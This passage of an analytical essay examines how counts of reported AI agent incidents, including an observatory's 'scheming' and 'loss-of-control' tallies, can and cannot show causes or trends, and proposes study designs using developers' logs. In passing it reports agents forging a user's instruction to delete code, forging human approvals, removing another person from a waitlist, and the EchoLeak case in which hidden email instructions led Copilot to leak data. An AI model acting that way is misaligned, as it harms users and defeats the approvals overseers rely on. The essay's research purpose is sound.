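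Summerfield and colleagues had made a more substantial criticism in 2025, before the study, arguing that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes and on experiments that nudged models into bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this critique and answer that their incidents arose in ordinary use, where no experimenter was steering the model. That is a real advantage over laboratory tests, but a screenshot usually shows only the end of a conversation, and the user may have steered the model earlier. Their answer also doesn't resolve the complaint about anecdotes, because 698 anecdotes don't give a rate without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

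### Explanations for the rise

Growth in agent use could account for much of the increase. If people's greater willingness to post explains a factor of 1.7 and agent use grew 2.9 times in four months, the count would rise by a factor of 4.9 even if agents failed at the same rate. Whether use grew that much is unknown, but it isn't far-fetched for a period in which agents first became popular outside software companies.

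New products could be a related cause of the growth. The researchers list nine releases or groups of releases during the study period, including OpenClaw in November and new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in February. An agent that can delete mail and run commands has more ways to go wrong than a chatbot that only writes text, even if both use the same model. The timing fits fairly well, because most of the growth came late. The daily average was 2.0 incidents in the first month, 3.6 over the next 88 days and 10.0 in the last month. A burst of new products could produce that pattern, but so could a change in the models themselves.

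Better evidence could also raise the count without any extra failures. Under the scoring rules, a post without a transcript should get 0, though the model accepted a case about malicious software packages based on an email exchange. A post with an incomplete transcript may get a 4. Because so many incidents scored exactly 5, many more posts would pass the threshold if users switched from cropped screenshots to full logs. Full logs are easy to share from coding agents because the whole session is text in a window. This switch would raise the accepted share of screened posts, and that share did rise.

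People may have become more willing to share incidents, particularly in the last month, which included both Shambaugh's and Yue's stories. The team removed repeat posts about these cases, but it couldn't remove posts by people who read about Yue's inbox and decided to share something similar that had happened to them. The growth in screened posts should capture some of this effect, but it would miss any change confined to people with good evidence of an agent's misbehaviour, who wrote only a tiny share of those posts.

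The remaining explanation is that the models became more likely to act against instructions. Newer agents that keep trying after they meet an obstacle might well circumvent more restrictions. The data don't rule this explanation out, but they don't favour it over the others.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They write that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme, and that the rise could come from wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting. They also note that X overrepresents technology professionals and that many developers can't share their employers' transcripts. They are less careful in the abstract, where they present the 4.9-fold rise as an increase in "real-world incidents" rather than in reported ones. Most readers of the coverage will have seen only that version.

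### The counts since March

According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory found 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and had identified 1,664 by August 9. In the 30 days to August 7, it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) and other outlets led with the near doubling in July. Over a longer period the figures look quite different:

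| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The daily count had fallen by about half between March and June, so the rise in July mostly returned it to its earlier level. The 30 days to August 7 set a record of 338 incidents, but the March peak of 10.5 a day would give 315 over the same length of time, and the difference is smaller than one standard error. The jump from June to July, however, is far too large to be chance.

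Agent use probably grew between March and July, and if so, reported incidents per unit of use fell. That fall is no better evidence that behaviour improved than the winter's rise was that it worsened, because people may also have grown tired of posting about deleted files. But a count that halves and then doubles within five months probably reflects something that changes quickly, such as product launches or what people on X are talking about.

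None of the press reports on the July figures names the scoring model or gives the number of posts screened, so the comparison with screened posts, the original study's best argument, isn't available for the summer. A new scoring model or a longer list of search terms could also have shifted the count.

One change is in the name. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory counts a case as a "loss-of-control incident" if the evidence clearly points to scheming or something close to it. The study defined a "scheming-related incident" in almost the same way, so the inclusion rule seems to have stayed the same while the label became more alarming. In one recent case, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from a class waiting list to get its user a place. The agent pursued its goal in a way its user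 may not have wanted, but few people would call that a loss of control.

Other incidents are more worrying. Sina describes an agent that forged an instruction, in its user's writing style, to delete a directory of source code, and other agents that forged the human approval they needed. The observatory also told reporters that a growing share of incidents show more severe deception or misalignment. If that judgment rests on the original 0-to-9 score, better evidence could also have raised that share.

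The observatory acknowledges the limits of its source. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and that the observatory thinks its figures are too low because a failure counts only if someone notices it and posts about it on X. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) also reports the observatory's warning that the numbers depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems.

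### Data that would decide between the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Fewer of the last month's incidents survive a second reading | Two people's scores for all 384 incidents from the first and last months, with dates hidden |
| Better evidence | Posts scoring 5 become more common relative to those scoring 3 or 4 | Scores for all screened posts, by month |
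| New products | The rise is much smaller for products available throughout | Incidents by product |
| New habits of sharing | More of the people who see a failure post about it | Repeated surveys of people who use agents |
| More use | Failures per agent session stay level | Number of sessions per month, from developers |
| Changed behaviour | Failures per session rise for the same kinds of task | Reviews of randomly chosen sessions |

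The observatory could do the first three with material it already has. Rereading all 384 incidents would take two people perhaps a week. If rereading confirmed 33 of the 65 incidents from the first month and 160 of the 319 from the last, the rise would still be nearly fivefold, and most of the criticism of the classifier would no longer stand. If it confirmed 50 and 110, the rise would be 2.2-fold, not much more than the growth in screened posts.

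Only developers can supply the session data. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, calls for privacy-preserving monitoring of ordinary use of AI models, both inside the companies that develop them and among their customers. The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. Disclosure would add cases that are never posted on X, but if companies published only the incidents and not the number of sessions behind them, the count would still lack a denominator.

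## What incident data can show about causes

People who ask why AI systems fail may want to know what caused one failure or what makes failures more common. A company whose agent has deleted its files is asking the first question, which requires detailed records of that event. A regulator is asking the second, which requires comparing uses that failed with uses that didn't, however detailed the records of the failures are.

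### The causes of one incident

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for the first question. They adapted it from methods in aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the conditions and the organization behind it. In their version, three kinds of factors form a chain that ends in the incident:

| Factor | What it covers | Example | Records that could establish it |
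|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools | In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations | The instructions in force, change logs, logs from each component |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks its access to a customer's order history | The user's request, everything the agent read, tool versions and error messages |
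| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to build it again | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and arise from the other two kinds of factors. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in what an agent did, without assuming a human-like mind. The category is too broad to be used alone to identify alignment failures, because its decision errors include both misreading what a user wanted and prioritizing the wrong goal.

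Public information about an AI failure can leave its cause unclear. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the instructions arrived by email and that Copilot's safeguards stopped neither the instructions nor the leak. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Even these might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

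Investigators can learn more by replaying an incident. Suppose they run the same version of an agent 50 times with a malicious email in the inbox and 50 times without it, and the agent leaks data in 35 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it. The email was then almost certainly a cause. They can repeat the test with a stricter filter or fewer permissions to see whether either would have prevented the leak. To replay an incident, they need the exact model version, settings such as temperature, and tools in the same state as on the day of the incident.

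Reporters almost never have such records. Users' prompts may contain personal information, and developers keep much of the connecting code secret. Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. A 30-day log of the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox would have expired almost three months before AIID's editor created an entry.

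AIID's editors therefore ask only whether the harm would probably have happened anyway without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system can be implicated by this test without being solely responsible, and that the test doesn't prove that the system had a technical defect or that the developer acted unlawfully. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, the software may have worked as its makers intended.

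The editors also apply this test only to AI. If an agent deletes a shop's orders and there is no backup, either removing the agent or having a backup would have prevented the loss. AIID records the agent's part because AI is its subject, so nobody can use its rows to work out how much of the harm better backups would have prevented.

### Why a list of failures can't reveal risk factors

Suppose a dataset has 500 failures by AI agents, and in 400 of them the agent could act without a person's approval. It is tempting to conclude that approval steps prevent failures. But that depends on how common such steps are among all tasks, including those that went well:

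| Share of all tasks without an approval step | Failure rate without approval, relative to the rate with it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 95% | About a fifth as high |

The same 500 rows are compatible with approval steps being very helpful, useless or harmful. In the last case, tasks without approval make up 95 percent of use but only 80 percent of failures, so they are safer than the rest. (People may skip approval mainly for easy tasks, so even this wouldn't show that approval causes failures.)

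Collecting 5,000 failures instead of 500 wouldn't help establish causes, because the data would still lack the tasks that nobody reported, such as those from Yue's trouble-free weeks with a test inbox. A list of failures can still suggest causes to investigate, and a well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible.

### When the suspected cause affects recording

Dividing by exposure solves only part of the problem, because whatever affects failures may also affect how many of them enter the dataset. Suppose a new law requires companies to test their agents and report failures. The tests cut failures by 30 percent, and the reporting duty doubles the recording probability:

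| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 700 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 140 |

If a law cuts failures by 30 percent but doubles the probability that each failure is recorded, recorded incidents rise by 40 percent (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). The law appears to have made things worse even though it reduced failures, because the recorded count reflects only the product of the two changes.

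The same error can arise when analysts compare developers. Suppose two developers' agents do the same number of tasks. The first developer monitors every session, has 100 failures and publishes 40 of them. The second does little monitoring, has 400 failures and publishes 20. An analyst who sees only the published cases would find twice as many failures at the first developer and might conclude that monitoring causes them. The first developer actually has a quarter as many failures but is eight times as likely to publish each one (40% versus 5%).

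### Mobile phones and violence in Africa

Conflict researchers have argued over a well-known result for this reason. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, asked whether mobile phones make organized violence more likely. They theorized that phones help armed groups coordinate attacks and keep members from leaving the fighting to others. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with UCDP's record of violence in 2008.

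In an otherwise average square without phone coverage, the chance of violence was about 1 percent. Coverage added roughly half a percentage point in the basic model, a 50 percent increase. In a model that allowed for fixed differences between countries, the increase was nearly 300 percent. Both models included distance to the capital, partly to allow for under-reporting in remote areas, but this doesn't remove the effect of phones themselves on reporting.

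Dafoe and Lyall (2015), in *From cell phones to conflict*, noticed that three studies based on news reports, including the original, found more violence where there was cell phone coverage, while a study of Iraq based on military records found fewer attacks. Phones may have worked differently in Iraq, where residents could use them to inform on insurgents, but reporting bias would produce the same pattern. Reporting bias should also make the apparent effect larger in rural areas, where news would otherwise travel poorly, and one of the three studies had found this.

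In Weidmann's comparison with military records from Afghanistan, the apparent effect of phones disappeared. This made the suspicion more concrete, but it didn't show how much violence the African data would have to be missing for the original result to fail.

Gallop and Weschle (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Non-Random Measurement Error on Inference*, developed a method for answering such questions. They randomly recoded as violent some squares that had neither phone coverage nor recorded violence, then repeated the analysis. UCDP had recorded violence in 182 of the 6,725 squares without coverage. In the basic model, the effect of phones lost statistical significance once the count of violent squares without coverage rose by about 10 percent, or roughly 20 squares. In the model that accounted for fixed differences between countries, it took an increase of about 63 percent.

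For comparison, news-based data for Afghanistan showed violence in 17 of the 72 districts without coverage, while military records showed it in 30, or 76 percent more. The African data are probably more complete, because UCDP's coders also used sources other than the media. The test also makes it rather hard for the original result to hold up, because it assumes that the data missed no violent squares that had coverage.

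The original researchers, Hollenbach and Pierskalla, responded with their own simulations in the *Supplementary Appendix for "A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data"* (2017). They added invented events to squares without coverage, mostly where other conditions made violence likely, and then estimated the effect of phones from changes within each square over three years. If the data contained 95 percent of the real events in those areas, the estimate was positive in 99.8 percent of simulations. If the data contained only 75 percent, it was positive in 86 percent of simulations, or in 66 percent when they placed the invented events completely at random.

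These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a positive estimate can still be indistinguishable from zero. Hollenbach and Pierskalla made a stronger point about Weidmann's other evidence, the finding that the effect shrinks among deadlier events. In the 2008 data, the effect shrank when they ranked events by UCDP's high estimate of deaths but not when they used the best estimate. Both rankings are partly arbitrary, since 325 events had a best estimate of zero or one death.

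The basic estimate of a 50 percent increase looks fragile, because about 20 overlooked squares could undo it. The estimate that allows for country differences is less fragile. Whether to believe it depends on how much violence in places without phones went unrecorded, which the African data can't show.

### Comparing failures with uneventful tasks

Researchers with access to an agent's logs can compare its failures with tasks that went well. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. Suppose researchers screen a company's logs and find 200 failures. For each one, they select four uneventful tasks of the same type, from the same product and week. They then check how many of these tasks had no approval step:

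| | Failures | Uneventful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 160 | 480 |
| Approval step | 40 | 320 |

The odds that a task had no approval step are 160 to 40 among failures and 480 to 320 among uneventful tasks, so the odds ratio is 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7. When failures are rare, this is close to the failure rate of tasks without an approval step divided by the failure rate of tasks with one. A full analysis would make the same comparison within each matched set of five. Either way, people have to examine only 1,000 tasks closely instead of millions.

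The failures and the uneventful tasks have to come from the same logs. If the researchers took the failures from X and the uneventful tasks from a company's logs, any difference between the two groups might reflect who posts on X. The codebook needs an inclusion rule that coders can apply to any session, and coders have to fill in the same fields whether or not anything went wrong.

Coders should also record the suspected cause before they learn the outcome. After a deletion, people reread the user's instruction and notice that it was vague, but they rarely reread equally vague instructions that worked. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, warn that data errors related to the outcome can have serious consequences for causal estimates. To hide the outcome, one person can remove the end of each log before another codes the instruction.

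### Before and after a new rule

To measure the effect of a law like the one above, researchers need a comparison group with the same reporting duty but without the new safety requirement. Suppose all companies must report failures, but only large ones must test their agents. Recorded incidents rise from 100 to 140 at the large companies and from 30 to 60 at the small ones. If the small companies' true failures stayed level, their recording probability doubled. Dividing the large companies' 1.4-fold increase by the small companies' twofold increase gives the true effect, 0.7.

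The comparison has to use ratios, because a change in recording multiplies the count. An analyst who subtracted the increases would get 40 − 30 = 10 and wrongly conclude that testing added ten incidents. A comparison group in a country without the reporting duty would also mislead, because its count might stay flat and the law would again appear to have raised failures by 40 percent.

This design assumes that the duty affects reporting equally in both groups, though large companies may comply more fully than small ones. It also assumes that exposure grows equally in both groups, unless the calculation accounts for it. The codebook needs separate fields for the failure date, the report date, the company, the jurisdiction, and whether the report was mandatory. Coders must apply the same inclusion rule throughout.

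If a law imposes both duties on the same companies on the same day, there may be no suitable comparison group. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting the reporting duty a year earlier, which would provide a baseline under the new reporting rules.

### Comparing versions of a model

To find out whether a new model fails more often than its predecessor, researchers have to compare the two on similar tasks. People tend to give a better model harder work, and this can reverse the result:

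| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 18 failures in 9,000 | 4 failures in 4,000 |
| Long tasks | 20 failures in 1,000 | 60 failures in 6,000 |
| All tasks | 38 failures in 10,000 | 64 failures in 10,000 |

The new version fails half as often as the old one on both short and long tasks, but its overall failure rate is about 70 percent higher because a larger share of its tasks are long.

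A developer can avoid this problem by assigning incoming tasks to the two versions at random for a few weeks, or by running both on the same tasks in a sealed copy of the original setting. Otherwise researchers have to compare tasks of the same kind, so the codebook needs fields for the type and length of each task and for what the agent had permission to do.

A codebook needs fields for the model's version, its standing instructions, and the code around it. Developers often change several of these at once, and without separate fields researchers can't tell which change led to an incident.

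### When nobody knows the recording probability

Researchers often have no suitable comparison, but they can still work out what different assumptions would imply. Dafoe and Lyall recommend two approaches from statistics. One, from Paul Rosenbaum, is to ask how strong a hidden bias would have to be to explain the result. In the example of the law, recorded incidents rose by a factor of 1.4, so failures fell if the recording probability rose by more than 40 percent. If the analyst can only defend the assumption that the recording probability did somewhere between staying the same and tripling, the true effect lies between a 40 percent rise and a 53 percent fall, and the recorded counts can't show whether failures rose or fell.

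The other approach, from Charles Manski, is to fill in missing data in the most and least favourable ways. Suppose researchers want to compare 1,000 tasks with an approval step and 1,000 without one, but 100 logs are missing from each group:

| | Failures in the 900 logs | Failure rate if no missing task failed | Failure rate if every missing task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | 9 | 0.9% | 10.9% |
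| No approval step | 45 | 4.5% | 14.5% |

The ranges overlap, so the difference could come entirely from the missing logs. If only 20 logs were missing from each group and the rest had similar failure rates, the ranges would be about 1 to 3 percent and 5 to 7 percent, and a difference would remain even in the worst case. The codebook should therefore require a count of tasks without a log, which researchers need to calculate these ranges, and the reason for each gap, such as an agreement not to store data.

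### Access to the logs

Most of these designs depend on data that developers hold. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders can't analyse incident records that stay inside a company, and that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Mandatory reports don't solve this, because they cover serious incidents and so produce another list of failures.

Two arrangements from late 2026 give outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential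 information and ask for delays.

Assessors with such access could run a case-control study if their terms let them randomly sample ordinary sessions. With incident files alone, they would have no comparison group, which is the same problem AIID's users have. Privacy is an obstacle because customers' sessions contain their code, emails and personal data. Assessors could reduce this problem by coding the sessions on the developer's premises and publishing only the resulting tables.

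Users can have logs too, as well as developers. A company that uses coding agents can often keep its own records of what they did, and people who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw may have the logs on their own computers. Researchers could recruit a few hundred such users and ask each to contribute every session from a given month. The volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but their sessions would include the uneventful ones that incident datasets lack.
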